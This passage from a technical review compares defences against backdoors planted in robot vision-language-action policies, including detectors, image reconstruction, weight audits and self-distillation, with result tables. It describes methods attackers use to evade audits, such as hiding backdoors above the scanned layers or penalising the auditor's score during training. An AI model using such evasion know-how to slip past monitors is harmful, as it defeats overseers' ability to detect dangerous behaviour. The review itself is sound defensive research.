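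These results do not hold for every attack. *TMT* tested its own detector and TrustVLA on three backdoors in OpenVLA-OFT: BadVLA, GoBA, which makes the robot handle the wrong object, and DropVLA, which makes the gripper open. Each detector learned from normal runs of three LIBERO-10 tasks and then monitored the other seven. The table gives the share of triggered runs each detector caught, and then the share of normal runs it wrongly flagged.

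| Attack | TMT | TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 0.6% |
| GoBA | 83.4% / 8.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% / 0% | 0.4% / 0.4% |

On GoBA, TrustVLA flagged normal runs more often than triggered ones. It still caught only 18.6% of GoBA runs when it had normal recordings of every task, so unfamiliar tasks were not the main problem. A robot under GoBA reaches for an object, grasps it and carries it, much as it would in ordinary work, so its internal activity may also look more normal than under BadVLA, which throws the robot off course. TrustVLA is a rival to the detector in *TMT*, so *TMT*'s tests could be biased against it, but Fu and colleagues did not test GoBA or DropVLA.

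The TMT detector has two small networks trained on normal runs. One learns what the tokens entering the language backbone usually look like, given those from the previous prediction. The other learns how each layer normally changes the tokens. It predicts the scaled difference (H₂ − H₁)/σ from H₁, where H₁ and H₂ are the tokens before and after a layer. A large error suggests that something unusual is happening inside the model. Either network can trigger an alarm.

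On new tasks, detection depended almost entirely on the network that monitors changes between layers. The token network alone caught 0.6% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs. But the layer network monitors only one layer transition, which TMT selects after flagging a first suspicious run on a familiar task, so the reported figures are for a detector that has already encountered the backdoor once. TMT would probably catch that first run, since the token network caught 95.4% of GoBA runs and all DropVLA runs on familiar tasks.

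False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear in the table, because triggers should be rare. If a GoBA trigger appeared in one of every 1,000 runs, then over 1,000 runs TMT would catch about 0.8 triggered runs on average and wrongly flag about 86 normal ones. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real, so an operator might soon start ignoring them.

The alarm also has to come quickly. For DropVLA, TMT raised its first alarm an average of 5.7 predictions after the trigger appeared. At OpenVLA-OFT's usual eight actions per prediction, that is about 45 control steps, which may be too late if the robot was holding a knife. For GoBA, the average delay was 0.3 predictions, which leaves more time to stop a long movement.

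*TMT* also tested GoBA on a real arm, with an eggplant as the trigger. In one run, the robot picked up a knife after being told to put a carrot in a pot. TMT detected every triggered run on two new tasks without a false alarm, but so did RND, a much simpler anomaly detector.

### Reconstructing the image without the trigger

TrustVLA repairs images in a similar way to Bera, an earlier defence from *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Bera is designed to erase triggers from every image without first checking whether the run is suspicious.

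Bera starts with successful runs on the user's own tasks and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the image-patch features. For each patch b in a new image, it measures the distance from normal as

s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

This distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies, so a small change in a stable feature can count for more than a large change in a variable one. Bera separately groups the patches by how much attention they receive in the middle and late layers, and keeps the most-attended group. It masks only the unusual patches that are also in that group. A small network trained on the user's images then fills in the masked areas, and the robot acts on the reconstructed image.

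Li and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning the fine-tuning data of OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a policy for robot hands. A checkerboard covering 10% of the view triggered a hazardous movement, such as hitting the table. On four real-robot tasks, the defense Bera reduced attack success from 90–97% to 3–13%, while normal task success fell by no more than about 3 percentage points.

Blocking the malicious movement did not always restore the correct one. With Bera, DexGraspVLA made the malicious movement in about 8% of triggered trials and the correct one in 74%. The robot presumably failed in some other way in the remaining 18% or so. Each rate comes from only 30 trials per task, but the gap suggests reconstruction sometimes removes or distorts details the robot needs.

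Bera did less well when the trigger was a red bottle cap that fitted naturally into the scene. This is a concern when defending against INFUSE, whose triggers are everyday objects. A trigger that is part of the task is even harder to handle, because a robot told to pick up the blue mug can't do so if the defence has erased it from the image. Fu and colleagues expect TrustVLA to stop the robot in such cases rather than repair the image. Neither Bera nor TrustVLA has anything to erase when the trigger is the arm's starting position.

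### Comparing the model with a trusted copy

A user who has a trusted copy of the base checkpoint can often avoid the backdoor by fine-tuning that copy instead. Comparing the suspect model with the trusted copy makes sense when the suspect model has something the copy lacks, such as training on the user's type of robot, or when someone wants to audit a published model.

The module reset that Zhou and colleagues tested is a comparison of this kind, at least as Fu and colleagues describe and reproduce it. Fu and colleagues rank the modules by how far their weights have moved from those of the clean base model, then restore the 20% that moved most to their clean values. On some suites, this worked far better for them than for Zhou and colleagues. After their reset, the INFUSE robot completed 77.2% of LIBERO-Spatial tasks and 61.4% of LIBERO-Object tasks with the trigger present, but only 15.0%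 of LIBERO-10 tasks and 1.0% of LIBERO-Goal tasks. The same reset did almost nothing against BadVLA.

An audit has a better chance of finding the modules the attacker trained if the user compares the downloaded checkpoint before fine-tuning it, when INFUSE should have changed only those modules. The user's own fine-tuning changes the action head far more than the modules where INFUSE sits, so a ranking made afterwards may point to the user's changes instead of the attacker's. Resetting the attacker's modules would also remove any useful skill they had gained.

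Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This check alone would probably flag clean models too, since most of a clean model also barely changes.

A more precise comparison would identify the trigger itself. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this for small language models without ever running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted reference from those of the suspect to get the change ΔW. It then takes each word or word fragment k in the vocabulary, obtains its internal representation x(k) from the trusted base model, and measures how strongly ΔW acts on it:

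σ(k) = average size of ΔW·x(k) over a layer's input matrices

The raw scores are not much use, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains about five clean models from the same base and uses them to estimate each token's normal score μ(k) and its spread s(k):

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and normally scores 8.8, with a spread of 0.4. Its z is 0.5, which is unremarkable. If "ledger" scores 3.0 but normally scores 1.0, with a spread of 0.25, its z is 8, so it is the better candidate despite its lower score.

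In Khilar's example, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. But finding the trigger did not show where in the model to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

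An attacker who knows how Khilar's scan works can defeat it. The scan covers the early layers, so one attack places the backdoor above them and fills the untouched layers with random noise of a realistic size. The scan found none of the eight triggers hidden this way, and the backdoors worked every time. Another attack adds the auditor's score for the trigger to the training loss, so that training implants the backdoor while keeping that score low. The scan then recovered no triggers at any penalty strength, down from two out of two, and neither attack success nor normal accuracy fell. The trigger still ranked first at some individual point in all eight of these models, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it.

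### What a visual version would need

An auditor can check a language model's fixed list of tokens, but no such list exists for objects that could appear on a table. The auditor would have to build one, with images of mugs, bottles, tools and toys from different distances and angles. The method would then measure whether the change in the suspect policy's weights acts unusually strongly on one object's features.

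The background would matter too, because an object spans several image patches whose features depend on the rest of the scene. Khilar handles the equivalent problem in text by averaging each token's representation over five neutral sentence openings. An auditor could similarly place each object in several ordinary scenes and average the results.

The amount of computation looks manageable. With 10,000 objects and five scenes each, the trusted model would process 50,000 images. This would take about an hour and a half at the speed Kim and colleagues measured for OpenVLA-OFT, about nine predictions a second. Training five clean models for comparison would take another 50 to 75 GPU-hours, assuming each takes the 10 to 15 GPU-hours needed to adapt OpenVLA to one task.

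INFUSE poses a harder problem because it changes the vision encoder. Khilar's method assumes that the trusted model's representation of a token is a good guide to what reaches each layer of the suspect model. Khilar also kept the token embeddings fixed in every model, so both models represented each word identically at the input. If an attacker has changed how the encoder represents a mug, the later layers receive features that the trusted model never produces. An auditor would have to scan the encoder too, starting from its first layers.

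The result would probably be a type of object, such as a mug, rather than the exact trigger, but that would be enough to test. The auditor could put a mug in front of the robot, or in a simulated scene, and see whether the robot still completed its task.

### Training the backdoor away once the trigger is known

Once a user knows the trigger, they can include it in training. *TMT* does this by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. It needs no trusted model because the backdoored policy still behaves correctly when the trigger is absent.

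The procedure starts with two copies of the backdoored policy, a frozen teacher and a student to be trained. The user sets up two versions of the same scene that differ only in whether the trigger is present. The teacher receives images only from the clean scene, but the robot carries out the teacher's actions in both, so every clean image has a triggered counterpart with the arm in the same position.

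The student then learns to produce the teacher's clean action for both images. If o is the clean image, õ the triggered one and u the instruction, training minimises

|student(o, u) − teacher(o, u)|² + |student(õ, u) − teacher(o, u)|²

The first term preserves the robot's normal skill. The second teaches it to act as though the trigger were not there.

In the two-weight model used earlier to explain why backdoors survive, this is like training with t = 1 instead of t = 0, so the weight v that encodes the backdoor now affects the error. If w is already correct and the learning rate is 0.1, each triggered example reduces v by 10%, so 50 examples leave 0.5% of it.

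The table shows success on the original LIBERO-10 tasks before and after this training.

| Attack | No trigger, before | Trigger, before | No trigger, after | Trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 0.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 95.5% |

This remedy restores the robot's skill more completely than any other here, but a user who doesn't suspect a backdoor can't make the paired scenes it needs. It also works only against the trigger in those scenes, so a second backdoor with a different trigger might survive.

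A detector could help the user identify the trigger. TrustVLA marks the region of the image that caused its alarm, and the user might recognise the mug there. The user could then record a robot's movements on a clear table, replay them with the mug in view, and pair the images from the two runs. Neither study tests this combination.

A user who does not know the trigger might try what Huang and colleagues did with language-model agents, which was to plant a second backdoor and then train it away. On a robot, this would mean teaching dangerous behaviour to a machine already suspected of having a backdoor, so it would be safer to do in simulation.

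### Tests on backdoors built to survive

Few of these defences have been tested on a model that a user fine-tuned on clean data after an attacker had planted a backdoor designed to last.

| Defence | Backdoors tested | Clean fine-tuning before the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Image filters and module reset | INFUSE, BadVLA | Yes, for INFUSE |
| Fine-pruning | INFUSE, State Backdoor | Yes, for INFUSE |
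| TrustVLA | INFUSE, BadVLA | Yes, for INFUSE |
| TMT detection and self-distillation | BadVLA, GoBA, DropVLA | None reported |
| Bera | Poisoned fine-tuning data | No |
| Trigger recovery from weights | Language-model backdoors | No |

TrustVLA is the only defence with good results in this situation, but the clean fine-tuning in its test barely changed the models. Guo and colleagues trained their backdoored model further on clean data when they used the backdoor as a watermark. Long training gradually weakened the backdoor, but they did not combine this training with a defence.

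Clean fine-tuning could make detection harder, because a weakened backdoor may leave a fainter signal inside the model. Fine-tuning also changes the model's normal activity, so the user would have to record new clean runs and recalibrate the detector after each round of training.

An attacker who anticipates fine-tuning can also try to evade detectors. Fu and colleagues trained two BadVLA models to imitate normal internal activity when the trigger appeared, but the TrustVLA detector still flagged all 50 triggered runs of each. This small test covered only one form of evasion, and Khilar found that a similar training penalty defeated trigger recovery with no downside for the attacker.

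Self-distillation is more likely to work against INFUSE, which relies on users never training on images of the trigger. One could test this by taking an INFUSE model that a user had fine-tuned on new tasks, applying self-distillation with the mug in view, and measuring task success with and without the mug. Freezing the vision encoder and language backbone in some copies during self-distillation would show whether training the action head is enough to stop the trigger from working, or whether the modules where the attacker planted the backdoor must be trained too.
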